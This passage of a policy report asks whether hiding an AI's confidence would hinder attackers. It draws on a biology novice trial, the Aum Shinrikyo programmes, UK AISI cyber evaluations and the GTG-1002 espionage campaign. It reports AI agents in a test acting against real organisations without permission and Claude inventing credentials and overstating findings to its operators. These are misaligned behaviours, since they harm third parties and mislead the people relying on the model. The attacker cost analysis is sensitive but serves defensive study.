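A blanket warning that any answer may be wrong could make more users cautious. It doesn't help them choose which answers to check, but it may raise their estimate of the error rate enough to make checking everything seem worthwhile. Kim and colleagues' random hedges had a similar effect on trust, although the groups that saw them didn't search significantly more overall. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust, but they observe that the major chatbots already carry such warnings and people still accept wrong answers without much thought.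 A small standing notice probably has little effect on regular users, but a prominent warning on each hazardous answer might undo some of the benefit of withholding confidence.

### How far this applies to attackers

The participants had little reason to check. Kim, Spatharioti, Steyvers, Villavicencio and their colleagues paid people fixed amounts or an hourly rate, so a wrong answer cost them almost nothing and skipping a slow check was sensible. An attacker who could lose months of work has much more reason to check. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 39% of people said that an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check an AI's answers. These experiments therefore probably overstate how often a determined attacker would fail to check.

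Motivated people can still check answers poorly. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment reported carefully verifying the answers by web search and being very confident in the results, but got half of the yes-or-no questions right, no better than guessing. The novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio study were also overconfident, although most had tried to verify what they read.

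Attackers also have fewer people to ask. They can look things up and read sources, the most common methods in Warren and colleagues' survey, without telling anyone what they are doing, but they can't safely describe the whole problem to a specialist or a colleague. This may matter more than it seems, because an expert can notice a mistake that the attacker never thought to check. In the first car experiment, for example, nobody asked again about the tiny cargo space, which someone who knew cars would probably have questioned.

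Biswas and Lin found that users' questions and objections were concentrated in some conversations. If some attackers are likewise more prone to check than others, withholding confidence would mostly hinder the careless ones, who are also more likely to fail for other reasons, and would do less to stop the careful ones, who are probably more dangerous.

Finally, an attacker can learn from failure, which most of these experiments didn't allow. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a sample chatbot answer with a confidence label, source information or neither. The labels had small effects on how people saw the chatbot, but those effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. An attacker whose first attempt fails would have a reason to doubt every answer, however confident the model sounded. Withholding confidence is therefore most likely to leave errors unnoticed before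 the first informative failure, which may come within seconds in software testing but could take months in a laboratory.

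## Biology: wrong advice, laboratory tests and hands-on skill

In biology, finding out whether advice works usually means doing an experiment, which takes days, equipment and some practice. If novices fail mainly because they lack hands-on skill, withholding an AI's confidence makes little difference, since it can only make wrong advice harder to spot. Most of the evidence on whether wrong advice or poor technique causes more failures comes from one large trial and a later analysis of what its participants did.

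### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and 76 to use only the internet. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using only low-risk materials.

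Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out which equipment they needed and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt a task as many times as they liked. The researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The AI group could check an answer by switching between models, using several at once, searching the web or watching videos. The models ran without safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, including how to reduce hallucinations, so they knew that a model could be wrong. In the cloning task, where they joined pieces of DNA into two larger molecules called plasmids, they could also send their products for sequencing and get the exact order of the DNA bases within 24 hours.

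The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production). Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The table's success rates for each task come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial. The ratios come from Hong and colleagues' paper.

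| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes accurately | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

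None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

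The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is the most likely reading. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, all except the last step of cloning.

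The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and in fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success rates was statistically significant.

Many experts had expected the trial to show a larger benefit from AI. A collaborator on the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, recalls that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AI had also substantially helped the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study with computer-based biology problems. This benefit did not fully carry over to laboratory work, and at first a lack of hands-on skill seemed to explain why.

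### The cloning task

Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that AI would raise the success rate at cloning from 58.5% to 85.5%, a bigger improvement than they assumed for either of the other core tasks. In the trial, cloning was the only task at which the AI group did worse.

The first part of the task needs no laboratory. Participants had the sequences of 17 pieces of DNA and of the two plasmids they were supposed to build, and had to work out which pieces to join and how. Hong and colleagues report that the AI models often gave wrong sequences and materials, although this work is mostly comparing text, which a model should be good at. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but weren't noticeably quicker to request the right ones.

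In the trial's records, choosing the right materials appeared to be a minor obstacle. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials, 56 included the right pieces in their requests. Only 12 of those 56 produced both plasmids, which suggested that the other 44 had known what to do but failed to do it.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a different conclusion in November 2026. Working with others at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, of which the right ones were only a part, and had then used the wrong ones at the bench. The researchers therefore recounted according to what each person had used in their last attempt:

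- 77 people were in the AI group, and 60 of them requested materials.
- 33 of the 60 used the right pieces in their last attempt.
- 29 of those 33 also used a suitable method.
- 12 of those 29 succeeded.

Of the 60, 31 finished with a plan that couldn't have worked, however good their technique. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 17 failed anyway and 12 succeeded. That is a 41% success rate, about twice the 20% among all 60.

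### How much correct advice could have added

If everyone who requested materials had used the right plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. Its success rate would have been 32%, well above the internet group's 18%. But 35 of the 60 people who requested materials would still have failed in the laboratory.

A total of 25 is probably too high, because people who worked out the right plan were probably also better at the rest of the task. Across both groups in the trial, nine people succeeded at both cloning and virus production, compared with the four or so expected if success at one were unrelated to success at the other. Leaving out those who missed too many sessions barely changes the expected number. Hong and colleagues also found that the odds of succeeding at cell culture nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in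 scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning. Giving the right plan to the 31 who lacked one would therefore probably have produced fewer than 13 extra successes.

The 41% success rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 29 people. It is compatible with true rates from about 26% to 59%, which would mean 15 to 36 successes. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate "could be as high as 41%".

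With perfect technique, all 29 people with a workable plan would have succeeded, slightly more than would have succeeded if everyone had been given the right plan. Wrong plans and poor technique were therefore about equally serious in this task, and neither can confidently be called the main barrier.

The AI's expressed confidence could have helped only by steering people from a wrong plan to a right one. Results from JEV, the model in the earlier calculation, suggest how often that might happen. About 48% of its errors on practical laboratory questions were among the answers it was less sure of. Suppose the models in the trial had marked 48% of the wrong plans as doubtful, and half of the people who saw the mark had then found the right plan.

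| Situation | People with a workable plan | Success rate with a workable plan | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 29 | 41% | 12 |
| With this reliability signal | about 36 | 41% | 15 |
| Right plan for everyone | 60 | 41% | 25 |
| Same plans, perfect technique | 29 | 100% | 29 |
| Right plan and perfect technique | 60 | 100% | 60 |

Withholding such a signal would have prevented about three successes among the 77 people in the AI group. This estimate uses an invented figure for the share of people who find the right plan after a warning, and it ignores anyone who might have abandoned a right plan because of a false alarm. A better signal would help more people succeed, but no signal could help more than correct advice would have.

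Nobody has tested this directly, because neither study varied confidence cues. Hong and colleagues varied only whether people had access to AI, and Rodriguez and colleagues analysed records from the same trial. Participants saw whatever confidence the models expressed, could check answers against several models and the web, and had been taught to expect mistakes. About half of those who requested materials still ended with an unworkable plan. In this group, at least, seeing the models' confidence wasn't enough for people to find their errors.

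The novices may have noticed some of these errors. Asking for several pieces of DNA instead of the necessary ones looks like uncertainty, though a model could also have told them to do it. If they were already unsure, a warning that the plan was doubtful would have added little, because they needed a better plan. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer, judge an answer's quality or know what to ask next. A reliability signal could ease only the first two problems.

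### Why a failed experiment doesn't identify the mistake

Participants in the cloning task had an unusually good way to check their work. Sequencing shows the exact order of the bases in a product's DNA, so someone who had joined the wrong pieces could find the error by comparing the result with the target. Participants could send in up to four samples of each plasmid every day. Sequencing took only a day and the trial provided everything, so checking was far easier than it would be for someone working in secret.

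But sequencing needs a product, and pieces that don't belong together may not join at all. The same can happen if the pieces are right but the person handles them badly. The people with the worst plans may therefore have been the least likely to get a useful result. Any of the 31 who ever had a product sequenced had good evidence of their mistake and failed to act on it, while the others never had that evidence. This difference matters, but the counts by last attempt don't show how many people were in each group.

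Someone who knew only that they had failed would have learned only a little about whether their plan was workable. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 31 (52%) had an unworkable plan. Among the 48 who failed, the share was 65% (31 people). The increase was small because people with workable plans also failed often.

An experienced biologist would have learned much more from a failure. Suppose they succeed 95% of the time when a plan is workable. Given the same mixture of plans, a failure would mean a 96% chance that the plan was wrong. They could also run a control, a parallel experiment that is known to work, to find out whether their technique or materials were at fault.

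Repeating the experiment helps, but slowly. Suppose a novice gets a workable plan to succeed in 40% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that a workable plan would fail every time drops below 5% only after six attempts. For the experienced biologist, that chance is 5% after one attempt. In practice, the novice's six failures would be even weaker evidence against the plan, because a novice who handles something badly is likely to do it the same way again.

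Other tests in the trial were less specific than sequencing. For virus production, the staff measured how much virus a sample contained. This test couldn't show whether a low figure was due to unhealthy cells, an unsuitable material or poor technique. A reliability signal could suggest where to look first, but novices would have trouble using it, since they may fix the right step and still fail because of poor technique.

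Lack of hands-on skill and undetected errors are therefore linked barriers. Skilled people learn more from each test, so they can more easily find out whether an AI's advice was right. Without that skill, someone may not know what to change even after a fast and accurate laboratory test.

### How hard hands-on skills are to learn

SecureBio interprets the trial's low success rates differently from Hong and colleagues, who attribute part of the gap to practical knowledge that is hard to convey in text, such as how to keep cells free of contamination and how to judge their health by looking. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Those with AI found the models less useful in week 8 than in week 2, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

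Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four colleagues at SecureBio, argue that people exaggerate this obstacle by treating very different skills as one. They arrange the skills by how long a novice takes to learn them:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
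| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They consider the skills near the top of the list a weak barrier because training materials are easy to find, people become competent within weeks, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. They cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. They accept that expert judgement, the skill at the bottom of the list, is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm doesn't require it.

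Their numbers on degrees and competitions show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but not that people can learn them alone. Students have teachers, and someone planning an attack can't easily ask one for help. The trial is better evidence because nobody taught the participants the tasks. Half of the internet group could measure small volumes accurately within about three days, faster than Jia and colleagues would predict for someone without supervision. More than half had mastered cell culture by the end. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that cell culture is hard because people normally learn it from a mentor.

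The tasks that combined technique with harder decisions went much worse. Only 12% of the internet group and 18% of the AI group produced enough virus, even though the virus was simpler to make than influenza. The trial also removed several obstacles by giving participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and by not requiring them to join the tasks into a complete project. However, they had only 156 hours, and a determined person could spend much longer.

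Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* makes the best-known case for taking the barrier seriously. She argues from the history of state weapons programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo that important know-how stays within the teams that developed it and that written instructions convey it poorly. Even well-funded programmes with trained scientists struggled to reproduce results. Jia and colleagues call this know-how communal tacit knowledge because it belongs to a group rather than to any one person.

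Much of the disagreement is about what an attacker would be trying to do. A state that wants a reliable weapon needs every skill on the list and an organisation to coordinate them. Jia and colleagues consider one person with a much simpler aim. Each argument could be right about its own case. The premise that simple skills would be enough for the simpler aim is the hardest for researchers to test, because a direct test would mean making something dangerous.

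Earlier laboratory experiments don't settle the matter. Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 pilot from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory*, as one of the few attempts to measure hands-on work. They describe those studies as small (ten or fewer participants), short, or both. Studies that small can reveal design problems, but they can't show whether AI doubles the success rate.

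People who think tacit knowledge is a weak barrier have more reason to be interested in confidence suppression than people who think it's a strong one. If basic technique is as easy to learn as Jia and colleagues believe, wrong advice causes a larger share of failures, and hiding which advice is doubtful could prevent more successes. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, most attempts would fail at the bench even with perfect advice, so suppression would matter less.

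### Errors on paper

Withholding confidence looks more promising against trained people than against novices. The closest evidence on trained people comes from Anthropic's virology trial, where biologists using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors on 18 points, an error rate of about 24%. If the errors were independent, fewer than 1 in 100 protocols would have no critical errors.

If a reliability signal had helped the biologists find and correct half of their errors, the chance of a protocol without critical errors would have been about 10%, more than ten times as high as without the signal. This is only an illustration, because it assumes errors are independent, which real errors aren't, and Anthropic didn't vary the model's confidence.

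Even a correct protocol can fail at the bench. If only four in ten correct protocols worked, the chance of success would be about 4% with the confidence signal and 0.3% without it, so the signal would still make success more than ten times as likely. A lack of hands-on skill therefore reduces the number of successes that withholding confidence could prevent, but leaves its relative effect unchanged.

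This assumes that laboratory skill is independent of the ability to notice errors on paper. In practice, people who are good at noticing a doubtful step are often good at laboratory work too. They would find more of the errors without seeing the AI's confidence, and would also learn more from a failed experiment.

### Newer models make fewer of these mistakes

Hong and colleagues' trial used models from mid-2025. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, those models made several consequential mistakes in the cloning task that models from 2026 no longer make. The older models also handled badly written questions much less well, which is a problem for novices because they tend not to know what information to give a model. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a repeat of the trial could find a larger benefit from AI.

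A reliability signal would also help less if the model's advice were better. Suppose a newer model led 54 of the 60 people to a workable plan instead of 29. If 41% of those with a workable plan still succeeded, that would be about 22 people. If the signal again marked 48% of the wrong plans and half of those warned found the right one, it would add less than one success, compared with three in the earlier example. Most of the remaining failures would happen at the bench, where a signal about the plan can't help.

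SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) describes mixed changes compared with earlier models and no distinct step change in biological capability. The model remained highly capable on SecureBio's tests, but those tests don't show whether a novice could use its answers in a laboratory, so they can't replace a new trial.

Safeguards are another difference between the trial and real use. GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in one of SecureBio's tests of dangerous questions when OpenAI's full production safeguards were on. An early version without the separate classifiers had rarely refused the same requests, and OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it. Participants in the trial used models without classifiers, so a novice using a public model might get less help than they did. Confidence suppression would matter only for questions that get past these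 safeguards, or that a model answers because they look harmless.

### Automated laboratories

Machines can already do some laboratory work, and a few companies run experiments for customers who send instructions online. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate what novices could do with AI tools connected to automated equipment. Such equipment could reduce the need for skill and the cost of testing, but it affects each differently.

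Automation most directly reduces the need for manual skill. A machine that measured, mixed and timed everything correctly could have made all 29 workable plans in the cloning task succeed. It would not have helped the 31 people with unworkable plans, because it would have carried out those plans just as accurately. It might even have removed a safeguard against error, since it may not detect a nonsensical instruction that an experienced technician can notice.

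Automation also makes tests more informative. When a novice's experiment fails, their technique may be at fault rather than the plan. If a machine successfully carries out 95% of workable plans, a single failure is strong evidence against the plan, just as it was for the experienced biologist. A user who could run several plans at once might not need to know in advance which was most likely to be right, because they could try them all and keep the one that worked. In that case, withholding the AI's confidence would only add extra runs.

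How much time and money the extra runs take depends on the experiment. A machine can reduce the labour and the number of repetitions, but it can't make cells grow faster, and materials may be expensive. For slow experiments with many possible errors, a user would still save a lot by knowing which decisions to check first. A machine can't supply a better plan if all the user's plans are wrong, although an AI model that reads the results might suggest one.

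Running more experiments could also raise an attacker's risk of exposure. A company that runs experiments for remote customers receives complete instructions and can refuse an order or ask who placed it. Each extra run gives the company more information, much as each repeated question does for the provider of a hosted model. Withholding the AI's confidence could therefore still hinder an attacker who depends on such a company, because they would have to place more orders. An attacker who owned the machine would avoid this risk, but would need the money to buy it and the skill to set it up and maintain it.

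## Chemistry and cyber: what it takes to test an answer

After a failed biology experiment, a novice often can't tell whether the plan or their own technique was at fault. A chemist can usually find out much sooner what they have made, and a programmer can often run a piece of code in seconds, so withholding a model's confidence should hinder them less. But even when the test is quick, an attacker may have to do something slow, dangerous or conspicuous before there is anything to test.

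### Two weapons programmes in one organisation

The most direct comparison of chemistry and biology predates modern AI. The Aum Shinrikyo cult released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people. It had also tried for years to make biological weapons. The same leaders ran both programmes with the same money and secrecy, so comparing them avoids many of the differences between terrorist groups.

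*オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the Japanese edition of a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. It reconstructs both programmes from interviews and letters. Several of the informants were on death row. The head of the biological programme didn't speak to the researchers, so their account of it relies on his colleagues.

One former member of Aum Shinrikyo lists 12 chemical attacks between November 1993 and the spring of 1995, two of which caused mass casualties. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the biological attacks appear to have harmed nobody.

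The programmes also differed in how well their members understood what they had made. Danzig and colleagues say that a chemist can measure the strength and purity of a chemical agent within an hour and easily calculate its likely effect. Aum's members largely understood what their chemical programme had produced. When batches went wrong in early 1994, the chief chemist could identify a colleague's mistake and suspected the product had become less pure.

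Testing biological products takes much longer and often involves animals, and living organisms can change or deteriorate in storage. Aum's members tested one product on mice and saw no toxic effect, but a few of the mice died, which left the doctor who ran the tests with some doubt. The cult released the product even though another member had fallen into a tank of it, nearly drowned and shown no sign of illness.

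When nobody fell ill, the leaders blamed the product, the equipment or the wind. Danzig and colleagues still can't tell which of several problems was decisive, or whether the cult ever had a dangerous microbe, though Bleek thinks it probably didn't.

Aum therefore had good evidence that its biological product was harmless, but it didn't know why and couldn't fix it. Secrecy made it hard to get a second opinion. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that the head of the programme kept his position because he ranked high in the cult, and that leaders often exaggerated their progress to please its founder. A reliability signal might have helped Aum decide which step to examine. But people who carry out an attack after a test has failed might also ignore a warning from an AI model.

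Leaders of the chemical programme also ignored warnings. A subordinate predicted that the first vehicle for releasing the nerve agent would catch fire. His superior overruled him, the vehicle caught fire, and one of the attackers nearly died of poisoning. This time, however, the cause was obvious, and the cult built a better vehicle.

Some of the difference between the programmes was due to the people in charge. Aum's chief chemist was unusually skilled, while the head of the biological programme had trained on viruses but was working with bacteria. Danzig and colleagues accept that this mattered, but think chemistry would have been easier anyway, because a trained chemist can learn more of what is needed from published literature. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when CNAS launched the study. The case can't show how much of the difference was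 due to the science rather than the people, because there is only one chief chemist and one chief biologist to compare.

### The cost of having something to test

Testing a chemical product may take an hour, but someone has to make it first. Production exposed Aum's members to poisoning and the cult to discovery. Accidents were common in both programmes, but the cult continued despite them.

In July 1994, people living near Aum's compound complained about a strange smell, and a second leak followed in November. Police found traces of nerve-agent production in soil samples, and newspapers reported the finding on 1 January 1995. The cult then hurriedly destroyed most of its chemical stock. When its leaders learned in March that a police raid was coming, they ordered a new batch at short notice for the subway attack. Danzig and colleagues estimate that this batch was about half as potent as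 the material used in an attack nine months earlier. They conclude that even lax policing seriously disrupted the programme.

A successful laboratory test also didn't show that the process would work in a factory. Aum built a chemical plant and assigned about 100 members to it, but the plant, which the United Nations later valued at about $30 million, never produced the nerve agent. A senior member blamed the project's leaders, who had tried to transfer the laboratory process directly to the factory without the skills to manage such a large project. Testing the product also couldn't show whether the cult could deliver it, which remained a problem throughout.

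### What a warning could save a chemist

The chemistry results described earlier don't separate wrong advice from failed execution. Nobody had to carry out JEV's answers, and Anthropic's trial with ten chemists was too small to divide failures reliably by cause. The best available breakdown still comes from the cloning task, where wrong plans and poor technique were about equally serious. Trained chemists might make fewer practical mistakes than those novices, so wrong advice would account for a larger share of their failures.

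Suppose a trained chemist needs five answers from a model with JEV's error rates on the chemistry questions. On average, the model marks two of the five as doubtful and gets 1.35 wrong. If each error spoils one batch before the chemist finds and corrects it, an average of 1.35 batches will fail. With a reliability signal, the chemist can check and correct the two doubtful answers on paper first, which reduces the average to 0.31.

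Withholding the signal would therefore cause about one extra failed batch. That might matter little to a chemist with plenty of time and no neighbours to report a leak. But if one failed batch in five caused a leak that somebody reported, the chance of at least one report would be about 24% without the signal and 6% with it. The leak rate is invented, but Aum's history shows that the risk of being reported can matter more than the lost time.

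The benefit depends on whether the chemist can check answers on paper, as the testers of Claude Mythos 5 did. If they can check every answer this way, the signal only saves some calculation. A novice may be unable to derive the quantities, test the product or understand the result, so even an hour-long test is of little use to them. A competent chemist's test could expose a decoy answer as well as a mistake.

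### Running code as a test

Software is unusual because an attacker can often copy the target exactly. Someone who wants to break into a widely used program can install the same version on their own computer and try the attack there. The result usually comes within seconds or minutes, and nobody else sees it. If the attack fails, they can restore the computer and try again.

An AI agent, a model that can run programs and act on the results, can do all this without human help. Suppose one in five of its attempts at a program works. If the attempts are independent, ten of them have an 89% chance of including at least one that works, and the agent can find it by running them. The agent's confidence could affect the order in which it tries them but would make little difference to the outcome.

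An agent that can run all ten answers doesn't need to trust any of them, so it is much better off than the user in the earlier ten-answer cyber example, who usually failed even after checking every doubtful answer.

An answer can be easy to test even when it is hard to find. AISI describes a model that found a five-step way for an ordinary user of a shared computing system to reach other people's data. Finding it cost under £150 in computing charges. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

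However, a program can pass a weak test without doing what its author wants. It may work on the copy but fail on the target because the settings differ, or it may crash the target without giving the attacker any control. Running the program is conclusive only when the copy is close enough to the target and the test measures the right result.

### How the UK AI Security Institute scores attacks

Many cyber evaluations score a model on whether its attack works when executed. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to recover a secret piece of text that it should be able to get only by breaking into the test system. Graders can check for the text without judging the model's explanation, so a model that claims success without producing the text scores nothing.

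AISI uses 95 narrow tasks, including finding and exploiting software flaws, at four levels of difficulty. It also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step break-in to a company's network. The table combines results from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* and AISI's account of its later tests in May 2026.

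| Model | Expert-level narrow tasks | The Last Ones, full attacks | Cooling Tower, full attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | none reported | none reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | none reported | none reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | none reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | none reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

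Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. Three successes, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%, so the table can't show whether GPT-5.5 or the earlier Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones. Computing gives a slightly higher figure, 73%, for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. Developers have released stronger models since, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

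The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Three runs completed all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. An agent in such a range can often see whether a step has worked, so in many of these failures it probably knew it was stuck or ran out of computing time, rather than making a mistake it didn't notice.

Testing helps an agent much less when it keeps repeating the same errors. Suppose an agent gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time. If it can't test its work, it has about a 3% chance of completing all 32. If it can test each step and make up to three independent attempts, its chance rises to 97%, with fewer than four extra attempts in total on average. But if half of its errors recur on every attempt, its chance is only about 19%. The agent can detect these recurring errors but can't correct them, and a confidence score wouldn't give it the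 skill to do so.

Larger computing budgets improve the results. This may be because agents benefit from repeated attempts, but they could also use the extra budget to reason for longer. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers found that removing the limit on model output would raise success rates so much that their usual capability estimates would become unreliable. They also warned against treating any single benchmark result as precise.

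Answers are easier to test in the ranges than on most real targets. AISI describes the ranges as small, undefended networks to which the attacker already has access. A wrong action that could end an attack on a real network wastes only a little computing time in a range.

### Live targets

An attacker can't make a private copy of every target. They may not know which software a company runs or how its staff have configured it. Some systems exist only on the company's own servers or depend on equipment that the attacker can't buy. A copy also can't show whether a stolen password works on the real account. In these cases, the attacker has to test an answer by trying it on the real target.

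That action may leave a record or trigger an alarm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an example from the institute's own research. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers and discovered that agents in a cyber test had acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI was watching its own computers, so this doesn't show how often a victim would notice such activity.

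On a live network, a reliability signal could help an attacker avoid doubtful actions. Suppose an attacker needs to take ten actions and each wrong one has a 10% chance of raising an alarm. At JEV's overall error rate on the cyber questions, the chance of at least one alarm is about 31%. If the attacker has enough options to use only actions in which the model is confident, that chance falls to about 19%. These numbers are only illustrative because JEV's error rates come from a written test, but withholding confidence could plausibly hinder an attacker more on a live network than on a private copy.

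The attacker could still run fewer live tests by practising on an approximate copy. Open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones in hacking by several months, could help without a provider watching. Some live checks are also so common that they attract little attention. The benefit of withholding the AI's confidence therefore depends on how closely the defenders watch and how much the attacker can learn beforehand.

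### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-documented real case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

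Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved major steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to an attack or the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic says these errors made the operation less effective, "requiring careful validation of all claimed results", and remain an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

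An attacker can detect false login details fairly easily by trying them, although each attempt may leave a trace on the victim's system. During the campaign, Claude tested stolen credentials against many internal systems. The attackers' software also checked automatically whether an exploit had worked by seeing whether the target sent back a signal. Some of Claude's claims about credentials were still false, so an agent that has a decisive test available may not run it every time or report the result correctly.

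Claims about the importance of stolen information are harder to test, because no program can show that a document is secret or valuable. Someone has to know what is already public and what the attackers' employer wants to learn. Claude sorted large amounts of stolen data by likely intelligence value, so Claude's mistakes could have wasted an analyst's time or led the attackers to overlook something useful. A good indication of how likely each claim is to be right could help an analyst decide which to examine first.

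This is the closest known example of how an attacker responds when a model's confidence is unreliable. It wasn't confidence suppression, since Anthropic didn't cause the errors deliberately and hasn't described how the model expressed doubt. But the group had to check the model's claims, and did so well enough to break into several organisations. That fits the earlier calculation, in which an attacker who can check answers easily does more work but still catches the errors.

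It isn't clear from this case how much the extra work mattered. Anthropic gives no rate for invented findings, and doesn't say how long the group spent checking them or whether any intrusion failed because of them. Most of the 30 targets may have escaped because their defences were good, or because Anthropic banned the group's accounts during its ten-day investigation. A less experienced group might have had much more trouble telling real findings from false ones.

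Some outside experts also doubt that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claims. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, describes it as a hybrid operation under human direction. Another expert found several details plausible, including the need to correct invented findings. If people did more of the work than Anthropic estimates, they had more chances to catch the model's mistakes.

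### Where each task falls on the cost curve

With JEV's error rates, a reliability signal is useful in chemistry when a check costs between about 10% and 52% of the loss from an error. In cyber, the range is about 21% to 60%. Nobody has measured these costs for real attackers, so the placements in the table are only rough.

| Task | What a check involves | Likely value of a signal |
|---|---|---|
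| Running code on a private copy | Seconds or minutes of computing | Close to zero |
| Recalculating a chemical quantity | A short calculation by a trained person | Low |
| Testing a chemical product | About an hour, after slow and dangerous work to make it | Moderate, mainly through fewer failed batches |
| Acting on a live network | The action itself, which may raise an alarm | Potentially high if the attacker has other options |
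| Judging stolen information | An analyst's time and knowledge | Moderate when there is a lot to read |

Chemistry as a whole falls between software and biology in how easily an answer can be tested. A trained chemist can usually recognise a bad result sooner than a biologist can, but each failed batch takes time and may attract attention. Even with correct answers, the chemist needs suitable materials and equipment, and must avoid being poisoned and solve the separate problems of production and delivery. Aum had money, a skilled chemist and almost no police supervision for much of its existence, yet those problems still caused many of its attacks to fail.

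In cyber, an attacker's main difficulties are finding a working attack, getting access to the target and staying there unnoticed. AISI's results show that better models are quickly making the first easier. Defenders can still make the other two harder by fixing known flaws, restricting what each account can reach and watching for unusual activity. These measures also make it riskier to test an attack on a live target, which is where withholding an AI's confidence is most likely to matter.

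## Kinds of withholding compared, with their costs to honest users

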